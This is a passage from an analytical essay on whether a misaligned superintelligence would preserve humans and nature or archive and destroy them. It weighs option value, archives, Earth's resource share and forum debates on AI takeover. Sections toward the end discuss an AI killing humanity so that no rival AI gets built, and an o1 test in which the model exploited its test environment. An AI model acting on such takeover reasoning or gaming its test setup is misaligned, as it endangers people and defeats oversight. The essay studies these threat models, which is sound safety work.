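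A superintelligence would be better than a drug company at spotting promising species, which would raise the value of a few and lower the value of the rest. It might also need almost no resources to test a species. If *c* is zero, an extra species is worth pR(1 − p)ⁿ, which is never much more than R/(2.7*n*), whatever the value of *p*. With 1,000 other species and a prize of 1,000 units, an extra species would be worth at most about 0.37 units. With a million other species, the limit falls below 0.0004 units.

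This limit applies to a single problem. An AI with a thousand unrelated problems, each with its own prize of 1,000, could in principle get up to 370 units from the same extra species, if the species had about the right chance of helping with each one. So the case for keeping an obscure beetle is much stronger if an AI expects to face a great many different problems that living things might help solve. Someone who thinks a superintelligence will soon finish its engineering should expect it to value the beetle very little.

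The last species can also have a low value even when all the species together have a high one. In the first row of the table, the thousand species are worth about 900 units as a group. An AI about to clear the whole planet would be deciding about the group, and by this reasoning it would keep a good sample but not every species.

Martin Weitzman worked on which species the sample should contain. In "The Noah's Ark Problem" (1998), he compared each species to a library and measured the diversity of a collection by the number of different books in it. Noah has limited room and must choose whom to protect. Weitzman showed that he should rank species by

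(D + U) × ΔP / C,

where *D* is the number of books the world would expect to lose with the species, *U* is any direct value the species has, ΔP is how much protection raises its chance of survival, and *C* is the cost of protecting it.

Suppose two grasses have 100 books each and share 90 of them, while a fern has 60 books found nowhere else. The first grass is safe, and nobody values any of the plants directly. Protecting the second grass raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points and costs 1, so it scores 10 × 0.5 / 1 = 5. Protecting the fern raises its chance by 20 points and costs 2, but it scores 60 × 0.2 / 2 = 6, so Noah should take the fern. If the first grass instead has an even chance of dying out, the second may end up with the only copies of the 90 shared books. Its *D* rises to 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 and its score to 27.5, so Noah should take the second grass instead.

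Weitzman also found that Noah should give each species, with at most one exception, either as much protection as possible or none. An AI following this rule would pick distantly related species and abandon most of their close relatives, much as Evo 2 could manage without the mammoth but not without a whole class of viruses. The AI would also have to decide whether to keep a species alive or just copy its genetic information, a choice Weitzman's Noah doesn't have.

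### Clues about aliens

An AI could not work out from chemistry what other civilisations are like. An AI that expects to spread through space may eventually meet some, and human history is its only example of an evolved species that went on to build machines. This was the main reason the commenter in the *Wanted* thread gave for expecting even a gold-maximising AI to keep its history. He thought aliens would probably become the biggest threat to such an AI, so it wouldn't casually throw away evidence about them.

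One reader accepted that an AI would have this motive, but thought that acting on it would take only a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources. Each further unit of effort the AI put into modelling aliens would yield fewer insights, and fewer still that it could act on. This limits how much the AI would study, but it doesn't necessarily doom humanity, since even that tiny part could support a very large number of people.

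Another participant raised a harder problem. Even if humans were inexhaustible as a subject, keeping them would also have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of. The participant listed several substitutes:

- The AI could study other AIs and their history, which would exist anyway and might be more varied than humans.
- It could design new life forms and experiment on them, instead of passively analysing one history.
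- It could study non-human life, which also contains evidence about evolution.
- It could simulate or raise a few humans, and run many different scenarios with them.

The commenter replied that history is irreplaceable, and that an AI studying only other species would miss the most interesting parts of its own origins. He thought the AI would probably keep a large piece of the ecosystem too. But he granted that human history would matter less once the AI had met some advanced aliens, and said he wasn't overwhelmingly confident in the argument.

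Human history is also limited as evidence because it is a single case. Suppose the AI wants to know what share of evolved civilisations are warlike, and starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an estimate of 1/2. After one warlike example, humanity, the estimate rises to 2/3 by the standard formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), for *k* warlike cases out of *n*. Studying humanity for another billion years would leave *n* at 1. More study may show why humans fight, and so whether aliens would have similar reasons, but it can't show how common those reasons are.

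Non-human life is better evidence than human history of which features evolution tends to reproduce, because some features have evolved more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates developed camera-like eyes separately, and some degree of intelligence arose separately in octopuses, crows and apes. However, all of these cases come from one planet and share a distant ancestor. Simulated evolution could supply many more cases, but they would depend on the AI's own assumptions about how evolution works. Evidence from real history can show an AI that its assumptions are wrong, which is the best reason to keep some of it.

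In a separate forum exchange, someone argued that an AI wouldn't need actual humans to have good models of aliens. Another person replied that humans use very little of the solar system's resources, and that the AI might think there was a tiny chance that no model would be quite as good as the real thing. The first person answered that killing humanity early might give the AI a slightly larger chance of not being stopped. This is a serious difficulty because humans are most dangerous to an AI when it is new, but would be useful as evidence about aliens only much later, if at all.

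The *Wanted* thread also includes a reason to keep humans that doesn't involve studying them. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, told one participant in an interview that humans could serve as a backup for machines, because if all the machines disappeared, people would eventually build them again. This would be of little use to a paperclip maximizer, since the new machines might have a different goal, and dormant copies of itself would make a better backup.

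### Complexity as a resource

The essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* tries to make the case without naming a particular use. It treats learning as compression, in which an intelligent system finds patterns in the world and stores them compactly. Better compression means more accurate beliefs, which help with almost any goal, so nearly every superintelligence should want more complex material to learn from. The essay argues that an AI can't get this material by running simulations, because they only unpack patterns it already has. It concludes that complexity from outside is very valuable, and that human civilisation is the largest known source of it.

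The essay draws an unusually hopeful conclusion from this. A paperclip maximizer might one day compete with a screwdriver maximizer expanding toward it, and can't be sure which patterns would help it win. Once it was safe, it would leave humanity alone, since interference would spoil the data. It might escape into space without people ever knowing, and stay behind only to observe. The result would be a reserve rather than the archive or zoo that most versions of the argument predict.

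The essay cites environmentalism, the protection of isolated islanders from outside contact, and the sterilisation of Mars probes as evidence that intelligent beings come to value complexity. Only the last is much help, because scientists sterilise probes partly for a practical reason, to avoid mistaking bacteria from Earth for Martian life. Many people protect forests and islanders because they care about them, and the question is what an AI would do if it didn't care.

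Simulation can teach something new, because knowing a system's rules doesn't mean knowing what follows from them. The essay claims otherwise and uses self-play in chess as its example, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The essay is right that self-play can't reveal facts about the outside world that the rules leave out, but much of what an engineer wants to know is what follows from rules that are already known.

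A critic of the essay asked how likely it was that a flourishing society of happy humans would be the best of all the ways to arrange molecules to produce useful surprises. The AI might learn more from enslaved humans, an engineered species, or a carefully designed chaotic machine. The essay's author answered that interference contaminates the data, much as training a language model on another model's output does. This is a good reason for the AI to leave alone anything whose undisturbed behaviour it wants to know about. But experiments are interference too, and Spinner and colleagues found that a single experiment, in which researchers deliberately made mutants of an enzyme, could match a decade of natural sequences.

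Two ideas from the theory of computation make the case for complexity more precise. The first is computational irreducibility, which Stephen Wolfram developed in the 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than it takes to run the process. His best-known example is Rule 30, which fills a grid with black and white cells one row at a time. Each new cell copies the color of the cell above and to its left if the other two cells above it are both white. Otherwise, it takes the opposite color. If the first row has a single black cell, the column below that cell looks random. Nobody has found a real shortcut to the millionth cell in that column, or proved that none exists.

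If evolution is like this, even a superintelligence with perfect knowledge of physics couldn't deduce what a rainforest contains. It would have to observe the forest or run a simulation about as laborious as evolution. But irreducibility limits only how far the number of steps can be cut, so a fast computer might get through them far sooner than a forest does. Irreducibility also gives the AI a reason to preserve the living forest only if it wants to know what that particular forest will do next.

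Charles Bennett's idea of logical depth, from 1988, measures how much work has gone into an object. Describe the object as a string of symbols *x*, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. In a common version of the definition, the depth of *x* is

D(x) = min { running time of p : p prints x, and length of p ≤ K(x) + s },

where *s* is a small allowance for programs slightly longer than the shortest. A crystal is shallow, because a short program can print its repeating pattern quickly. A random string is shallow too, since its shortest program more or less contains the string and only has to copy it out. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. Bennett thought of living things as deep, because a long history seems to be the most plausible explanation of their structure.

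Bennett gave the example of a table of the planets' future positions. It contains hardly any information beyond the laws of motion and a few starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation. Life might be valuable to a superintelligence in the same way, as the output of a calculation that took four billion years.

Keeping something saves the AI a calculation only if the AI would otherwise have done that calculation. If you scramble the name of a street a trillion times with a standard cryptographic function and write down every millionth result, the list is almost certainly deep, because a short program produces it and nobody knows a quick way to do so. But no one has any use for the list. Suppose something would take a million units of resources to recompute, could contribute only 50 units to the AI's goal, and has a 1% chance of being needed. Keeping it is worth half a unit, however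 much recomputing it would take, because the AI would never spend a million units to gain 50.

An enzyme is a better candidate than the list because it does something engineers also need to do, which is to speed up a chemical reaction without much heat. But depth measures the work needed to reproduce exactly the same object, and an engineer needs only something that does the job. If a great many different molecules would speed up the reaction equally well, the AI may find one with far less work than evolution needed to find the enzyme.

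## Would a record serve it as well as the living thing?

An AI that has recorded an enzyme's genetic sequence doesn't need the forest where the enzyme evolved. In the forest example, the AI did better by recording the forest and then clearing it than by waiting, unless the record missed almost half of what the AI could have used. Whether a real record would capture enough depends on what an archive can hold and what the AI would later want from it.

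### The size of the archive

Mora, Tittensor and colleagues (2011), in *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?*, estimated that the Earth has about 8.7 million species of eukaryotes, give or take 1.3 million. Suppose an archive keeps one genome for each, with an average length of a billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits, and the archive needs

8.7 × 10⁶ species × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

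or 2.2 petabytes.

A billion letters per species is a reasonable assumption. Blaxter, Lewin and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth BioGenome Project Phase II*, describe the next stage of an international effort to sequence every named eukaryotic species. They expect 150,000 species to yield over 200 trillion letters of finished sequence, or about 1.3 billion each. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, used higher averages from genome databases, about 4.5 billion for animals and 6 billion for plants. If every species had as much DNA as the average plant, the archive would grow to 13 petabytes.

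Synthetic DNA can store data very compactly. Columbia Data Science Institute's *New Coding Strategy Maximizes Data-Storage Capacity of DNA Molecules* describes a method that packs 215 petabytes into a gram, so the 2.2-petabyte archive would weigh about 10 milligrams. *Probing the physical limits of reliable DNA data retrieval* (Organick, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports recovering files from only about ten copies of each strand, which implies 17,000 petabytes per gram and an archive of 0.13 milligrams. The largest file recovered was only 18 kilobytes, so that density is an extrapolation.

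The number of species is much less certain than Mora's margin of error suggests. Estimates range from 2 million to 3 trillion (Wiens 2023, *How many species are there on Earth?*). But even 3 trillion genomes of a billion letters each would weigh about 3.5 kilograms at the lower of the two densities, and most of those species would be microbes with far shorter genomes.

Landenmark and her colleagues estimate that the biosphere contains 5.3 × 10³⁷ letters of DNA, weighing about 50 billion tonnes. That is roughly 6 × 10²¹ times as many letters as in the archive, but nearly all of them are copies. They count every copy as information because two genetically identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings, and because a species dies out if it has too few members. These are good reasons to count copies if the goal is to keep the biosphere running, but an AI that only needs to read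 the genes can ignore most of them.

Variation within a species would add little to the archive's size. Two people differ at roughly one DNA letter in a thousand. If that is typical of other species, the AI could store a thousand more genomes per species as lists of differences, and the archive would still weigh well under a gram.

Collecting the samples is much harder than storing the data, as Flicek (2025) points out in *Mapping the genomes of Earth's interconnected biodiversity*. The Earth BioGenome Project's *EBP Dashboard* counts 6,619 publicly available genomes that meet the project's standard, about 0.4% of the 1.67 million named eukaryotic species. The project has spent an average of $28,000 on each species so far, though Blaxter and colleagues think it could sequence the vast majority of named species for $3.9 billion in total. Biologists have found many species only once. For about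 half of all species, a single specimen yields less than a billionth of a gram of DNA, far too little for many current methods.

An AI clearing a forest would have an advantage over these biologists, because it would have to pick up everything in the forest anyway. It could sample each beetle before burning it. Its machines would need to be a little more careful than machines that only burned things, but that seems like little extra work for a superintelligence.

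### Recording people

A brain contains what its owner learned, so no genome can replace a record of it. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the size of such a record in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They didn't know how much detail an emulation would need, so they listed the memory required at several levels of detail. The last column below converts some of their figures into the weight of the DNA needed to store that much data at Organick's density.

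| What the emulation tracks | Memory for one brain | Weight as DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons firing, and their connections | 10 petabytes | 0.6 milligrams |
| Chemical concentrations inside the cells | 1,000 petabytes | 0.06 grams |
| Where groups of proteins are in the cells | 1 million petabytes | 59 grams |
| Individual molecules | 100 billion petabytes | 5.9 tonnes |

Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought the right level was between the first two rows. Even in the first row, one brain takes up more than four times as much space as the genomes of all 8.7 million species. Records of 8 billion people would weigh between 5 and 500 tonnes, still very little matter for an agent that can dismantle a planet. These figures are for the working memory of a running emulation, and a stored file might be smaller.

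A record of the brain at the level of individual molecules would weigh about 4,000 times as much as the brain itself. If every molecule matters, that is a good argument for keeping the original.

Nobody can make any of these records today. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, and the images alone filled 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about a million times larger. The researchers also had to cut the tissue into thousands of very thin slices to image it, so an AI that recorded a brain this way would destroy it.

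### What a genome leaves out

A genome does nothing without a living cell to read it. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium's genome from a computer file, but they had to put it into a living cell of a related species for it to work. An animal embryo also depends on molecules that its mother put into the egg, and a mammal embryo needs a womb.

Many animals also need microbes and older animals to learn from. The regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird, is now so rare that some young males have no older males to teach them, so they sing the songs of other species. A complete honeyeater genome wouldn't contain the missing song. A fig tree can't reproduce without the wasp that pollinates it, and the tree's genome doesn't include the wasp.

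An AI could record some of these things separately, by sequencing the wasps and the microbes, taping the songs, and mapping which species live together. A poor genome collection is therefore weak evidence that every record would be poor. It would be harder to record things that nobody thought to look for, or how a forest would respond to conditions it has never been exposed to.

Attempts to bring back extinct species show how much a record can miss. In *Probing the genomic limits of de-extinction in the Christmas Island rat*, Lin, Duchêne and colleagues (2022) pieced together the genome of a rat that died out between 1898 and 1908. Old DNA survives only in short fragments, so they matched the fragments to the genome of a living relative, the brown rat. They read the rat's DNA more than 60 times over on average, but nearly 5% of the genome was unrecoverable. For 1,661 genes they recovered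 less than 90% of the sequence, and for 26 they recovered nothing. Genes for smell and immunity were most affected. Tom Gilbert, who worked on the study, wondered in a statement from the Center for Evolutionary Hologenomics (2022) how the gaps would affect the animal's microbes, since he thinks genes help to determine which microbes an animal carries.

More sequencing doesn't fill these gaps. In a follow-up paper, *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) used the black rat as the guide, which cut the missing share to about 3.4%. When they simulated much deeper sequencing of a brown rat and matched it to the black rat, the gaps remained. Where two species have diverged too far, the software can't place a fragment.

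The rat is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would lose. Its DNA came from century-old remains, and most of the missing 5% is missing because the record was made too late. An AI clearing a forest would have fresh DNA in long pieces and could assemble a genome without relying on that of a related species.

The "dire wolf" pups of 2025 had even less of the original in them. Colossal Biosciences, which made them, said it had successfully revived the dire wolf, a predator that died out near the end of the last ice age. Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, explain that the company compared ancient dire-wolf DNA with the DNA of living relatives, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey-wolf cells, and cloned animals from the edited cells. The dire-wolf and grey-wolf lineages had separated about 5.7 million years earlier. Davinack and Daniels call the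 pups engineered members of a living species.

They also argue that even a perfect genome couldn't restore an extinct species, because a species is an unbroken line of descent. Descent matters a great deal to many conservationists, but an AI looking for useful chemistry has no use for ancestry as such. They add that one genome can't represent the variation in a whole population. An AI that kept only one might lose something it could use, though it could limit the loss by taking more samples.

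For some purposes, a fragment of DNA is enough. *Molecular Paleontology Meets Drug Discovery* describes efforts to bring back single genes and proteins of extinct species, and presents this as more feasible than bringing back whole animals. In *Resurrection of DNA Function In Vivo from an Extinct Genome*, Pask, Behringer and Renfree (2008) took a genetic switch from hundred-year-old museum specimens of the thylacine, an extinct Australian marsupial, and put it into mice. It turned on a gene in the cells that make cartilage, just as the mouse's own version does. The experiment required living mice but no living thylacine. An AI with a large archive might likewise keep a few living species in the laboratory to test the DNA it has stored.

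### Frozen cells, seeds and smallpox

An archive can also hold samples, which contain the cell's machinery as well as its genes. *Mammoth 2.0* notes that cloning an extinct animal is possible only if somebody preserved its living tissue before the species died out. Scientists had preserved tissue from the bucardo, a Spanish mountain goat that became extinct in 2000, and in 2003 they produced a clone that died minutes after birth. In 2020, a domestic ferret gave birth to a healthy clone of a female black-footed ferret whose cells the San Diego Zoo had frozen in 1988.

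Seeds are easier still, since a seed already contains an embryo and some food. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway holds over a million samples of crop seeds. When the war in Syria cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and sent fresh seeds back. But stored seeds slowly die and don't adapt to new pests. *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals* describes such collections as an "evolutionary freeze".

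In all these cases people are also trying to save the living thing. But with smallpox they wiped out the virus in the wild and kept samples, as the paperclip AI would do with the forest. Vaccination had ended the disease by 1980, and the only known live stocks of variola, the virus that causes it, are in two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the World Health Organization (WHO) planned to dispose of them in 1993, but the United States and other developed countries wanted them for research.

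In 1993, virologists argued in the journal *Science* about whether the smallpox virus's genetic sequence made the virus itself unnecessary. Brian Mahy and his colleagues thought the sequence and some cloned DNA fragments would be enough for future research. Wolfgang Joklik and his colleagues replied that a sequence couldn't show how the virus causes disease or overcomes the human immune system, and that nobody could foresee what scientists would later want to ask. Joklik's side was making the argument from option value, even for a virus whose genome has fewer than 200,000 letters.

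In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Somebody could presumably rebuild variola, the smallpox virus, in the same way, so destroying the stocks would be less final than it once seemed. But the researchers had to put the DNA into living cells they had infected with another pox virus, so this record, too, was usable only with the help of something alive.

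In 2013, most of WHO's scientific advisers thought live smallpox virus was still needed to develop antiviral drugs, but no longer needed for work on vaccines or diagnostic tests. WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, has long said that the stocks should be destroyed once essential research is finished, and WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that in 2011 it reaffirmed its earlier decisions. All the deadlines it set have passed. PHM's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing from a health campaign group, quotes a 2024 WHO report in which members of WHO's executive board asked for regular inspections to continue. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026, so the virus is still there 33 years after the first deadline for destroying it.

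Smallpox shows that agents do keep dangerous things they have beaten, in case those things prove useful, but that they may keep very little. The best way to learn how the virus behaves in people would be to let it infect some, but neither side in the dispute proposed that. People did have a strong reason to get rid of the wild virus, which killed about 30% of those who caught it. A machine that wanted only land wouldn't have the same reason to destroy a forest, but it might well regard free humans as a threat.

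### When a loss matters

The smallpox advisers judged the record one use at a time, and the same method works for the forest. Let *gᵢ* be the expected gain from use *i* and *cᵢ* the share of that gain that a record would provide. The quality of the record is then

c = Σ gᵢcᵢ / Σ gᵢ.

The share of a living thing's usefulness that a record keeps can be very different from the share of the data it keeps. A genome with 5% missing, including 26 genes, might be as useful as the complete one, or useless if the AI wanted one of those genes.

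The forest in the earlier example had an expected use of 10 units. Suppose those units break down as follows, again with invented numbers.

| What the AI might want | Expected gain | Share the record provides | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes and molecules to copy | 8 | 100% | 0 |
| How bodies grow | 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| How a whole forest responds to change | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

The record leaves out much of what makes the place a forest, but *c* is 87.5% and the AI loses only 1.25 units. In that example, waiting to study the living forest reduced the AI's payoff by 4.9 units more than recording it did, so the AI would record the forest and clear it.

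If we swap the first and last gains, so that the AI expects 8 units from watching the whole forest and 0.5 from its molecules, *c* falls to 12.5%. The AI then loses 8.75 units by relying on the record, and would do better to wait. People who say that no record could capture a forest are probably right, but they also need to show that an AI would have a goal that makes watching the forest more useful than studying its molecules. A paperclip maximizer would have more obvious uses for new chemistry than for a theory of forests. It could also keep most of the 8 units by leaving one patch alive, if a patch behaved enough like the whole.

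### Could anyone copy a person?

Some people think that humans are a special case because no record or model of us could be good enough. The forum post *AI Needs Us? Information Theory and Humans as data* assumes that a superintelligence would want to know as much as possible. It argues that the superintelligence would therefore have to keep humanity, because any model of people would be incomplete, just as any map leaves out some of the territory.

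The post's first reason is that a human life may have no description much shorter than itself. That would limit how far an AI could compress a record of the life, but the AI could still make one, just as any computer can copy a random string that nobody can compress. For people, the main limit is the size of the uncompressed record, and the roadmap's figures suggest that an AI could store it unless the record had to include every molecule.

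The second reason is chaos. The post uses the example of balls colliding on a billiard table, where small errors grow very quickly. If each collision multiplies an error by 50, an initial error *ε* becomes 50ⁿ × *ε* after *n* collisions, so an error of one part in 10¹⁵ ruins the forecast by the ninth. According to the post, a forecaster would by then have to allow for the gravity of somebody standing beside the table. Human societies are probably at least as hard to predict, and the post adds that rough statistical models tend to miss the rare events that matter most.

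Even if all of this is true, an AI might still have no use for living people. It needs to predict humans only while they can affect its plans. If it kills them, it no longer has to predict them, and their unpredictability may even be a reason to kill them. Because of chaos, a simulated society would soon diverge from the real one, but an AI that wanted to know what sorts of things human societies do could learn as much from a simulated history as from the one that would have happened.

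One reader of the post objected that an AI that wanted as much knowledge as possible would have just as good a reason to turn our atoms into a computer for pi, since the only way to learn more digits is to compute them. The poster answered that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. That may be true of an AI that values complexity, but the paperclip AI doesn't. Another reader thought an AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but could do without them once the simulations worked. This seems the most plausible use for living people suggested in the exchange, and it would support a temporary zoo.

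Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, has suggested a deeper obstacle. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he considers whether brains might contain quantum states that nobody can copy. The no-cloning theorem says that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state, and the proof is short. Write |0⟩ and |1⟩ for two states of a particle. A copying machine would have to turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must treat a sum of states as the sum of its results, and it turns |0⟩ + |1⟩ into

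|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩.

Two real copies of the original would be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩) = |0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩,

which is a different state. (Both lines leave out constants that don't affect the result.)

An unknown quantum state can't be copied, but this rules out a perfect copy of a person only if such states affect what people do. Aaronson suggests that some particles may carry quantum states that have gone unmeasured since the early universe, and that a brain might amplify one until it determines whether a neuron fires. No scan could capture those states, so nobody could predict the person's choices, perhaps not even as probabilities. He presents this as speculation that neuroscience could refute. If the brain's behaviour depends only on larger features, such as the strength of its connections, an ordinary scan might be enough.

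Even if Aaronson's speculation is correct, it gives the AI little reason to keep anyone alive. Nobody can read out the uncopied states, so the AI could observe their effects only in choices it couldn't have foreseen. A copy without those states would choose differently from the original, but it might be just as good at inventing things or explaining how humans think. The AI would need the original people only if its goal depended on what those particular people went on to do.

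## What would it cost to leave the Earth alive?

The paperclip AI clears the forest because the land is worth more to it than whatever its record of the forest missed. If the land were worth nothing to it, the AI would leave the forest alive even if living things were only slightly more useful than records. Many people expect all the land on Earth to be worth nothing to an AI once it can travel in space, because it could then use so much else.

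### The Earth's share of the solar system

The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of sunlight with area πR². At the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, that light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth therefore receives

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m ÷ 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, could leave a hole for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of the light.

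The Earth's share of the material is larger. It has about 0.22% of the mass of the planets, but most of the rest is in Jupiter and Saturn, which are largely hydrogen and helium. The Earth has half the mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that wanted iron and silicon, and couldn't yet mine the giant planets, would find no larger source near the Sun. In the longer run it might want the Sun, which, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The Earth has only three millionths of the Sun's mass. An AI that could use the Sun's matter would hardly need the Earth's, but the Earth would freeze if the AI took the Sun apart.

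Keeping only the people alive would take much less energy than keeping the whole planet alive. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes more energy than the food contains, but even if only a thousandth of the sunlight used ended up in people's meals, feeding everyone would take about half a percent of the Earth's sunlight.

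### Why a small share can still be too much

Yudkowsky wrote his essay to answer people who thought an AI would leave us alone just because the solar system is big. He compared the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, multiplied by Arnault's fortune, comes to $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send you that much, but that is no reason to expect him to.

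One reader objected to the example because Arnault has given large sums to charity. Another said that humanity would be asking to keep something it already had, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for money. A third observed that the Earth's share of the planets' mass is probably no larger than the share of the Earth's land that people set aside as national parks. But people create parks because they enjoy them or care about what lives there. Yudkowsky claims only that a powerful agent won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for something it doesn't want.

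The paperclip AI spares the Earth only if *B* is greater than *C*, where *B* is the number of paperclips it expects to gain from having the Earth alive and *C* is the number it gives up by sparing it. It makes no difference that *C* is a tiny share of all the paperclips it could make, because the condition compares *C* only with *B*. People become more generous as they get richer partly because a second million does less for them than the first, but the paperclip AI values its last paperclip as much as its first.

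But an AI that wanted only a few gigawatts might stop once it had them. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI went off to live on a single solar panel would call it a failure and build another. An AI that wanted only "enough" might also build a more ambitious successor, because the successor would supply enough too. As evidence that training produces persistence, he cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, but the model found a second fault in the test setup, used it to start a new copy of the software, and made the copy print the secret text o1 had to find. This shows how hard a system may work at a task, but the task was over once o1 had the text, so the test is weak evidence about whether an AI would want unlimited amounts of anything.

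Could people trade with a superintelligence for their sunlight? Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of these batches. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

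Freedonia saves one hour by trading with Sylvania. If it could save two by seizing Sylvania's land, the theory of trade would give it no reason not to, because the theory assumes that both countries continue to exist. After the car arrived, horses could still do useful work, but often not enough to pay for their hay. For trade to save us, people would have to use the Earth's sunlight to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with the same sunlight.

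### The first few years

All this assumes an AI that can already use resources throughout the solar system. At first, its computers, factories and power stations are on the Earth, and so are the nearest raw materials. Similarly, people still mine iron ore in Australia even though the asteroids contain plenty of metal.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would burn the living world for fuel even if there were far more energy elsewhere. It could use both the forest and the Sun, as long as burning the forest yields more energy than harvesting it uses. He recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the living world would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

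That is about right for land, but the total energy is small. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. The Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in about a day and a half, and the Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The fuel might help an AI in its first weeks if it were in a hurry, but it would be no use to an AI with a Dyson sphere.

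Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length, thinks the by-products of rapid industry are a much more plausible danger than either the fuel or the Dyson sphere. One by-product is heat. All the energy that industry uses on the Earth ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if industry adds a fraction *f* to the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature rises from about 288 kelvin (15°C) to roughly

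288 × (1 + f)^¼.

| Industrial heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate multiple of present energy use | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 600 | 7°C |
| 100% | 6,000 | 54°C |

The real warming would probably be greater, since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. An AI whose industry doubled every year from today's level would reach the second row in a little over nine years and the third about three years later, even if it didn't want anyone dead. It could avoid the damage by moving its industry into space early, but then it would have to build up from the Moon or Mercury instead of Earth, where its factories already stood.

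Soares shares the worry in the counter-letter that free people could build a rival AI, and thinks killing them would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to prevent it. Carl Shulman replied in the same discussion that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human being, and that these would use little energy compared with human bodies. Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

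These replies are convincing if the AI has already won. A new AI may not have the guards yet, and Christiano agrees that a weak AI might kill a great many people because it couldn't otherwise be sure they weren't a threat. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that fighting has drawbacks too, because people will resist an AI that wants their atoms, other AIs may stop trusting it, and the atoms are easy to replace. But if the AI could release a virus that killed everyone before they noticed, it would avoid most of the fighting.

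### What a delay costs

For an AI with plans beyond the solar system, delay would matter more than lost sunlight. The universe is expanding, and every year more galaxies become too distant to reach even at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the loss at roughly one part in five billion a year. A civilisation starting now could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a year's delay would put about four of them out of reach. The Sun is one of more than 10²¹ stars in the reachable galaxies, so giving it up entirely would be trivial by comparison.

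In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimates how long a delay we would need. His estimates match the three grades of preservation fairly closely.

| What survives | Delay | Share of the AI's eventual resources |
|---|---|---|
| People as brain emulations | Time to collect and scan them | Perhaps a trillionth or less |
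| People in shelters on a ruined Earth | Probably under a month | Below the cost of sparing the Earth |
| People on an undamaged Earth | Under three years, probably under one | Probably under a billionth |

The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume expanding. The zoo would survive, but the oceans would still boil. Christiano's figures are similar. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

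One of Greenblatt's readers objected that a billionth of the universe might still be a galaxy with a hundred billion suns. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that cared enough to give up a billionth of whatever it had. This is a fair reply about an AI with slight kindness, but the paperclip AI has none, and for it four galaxies' worth of paperclips is a great deal to give up.

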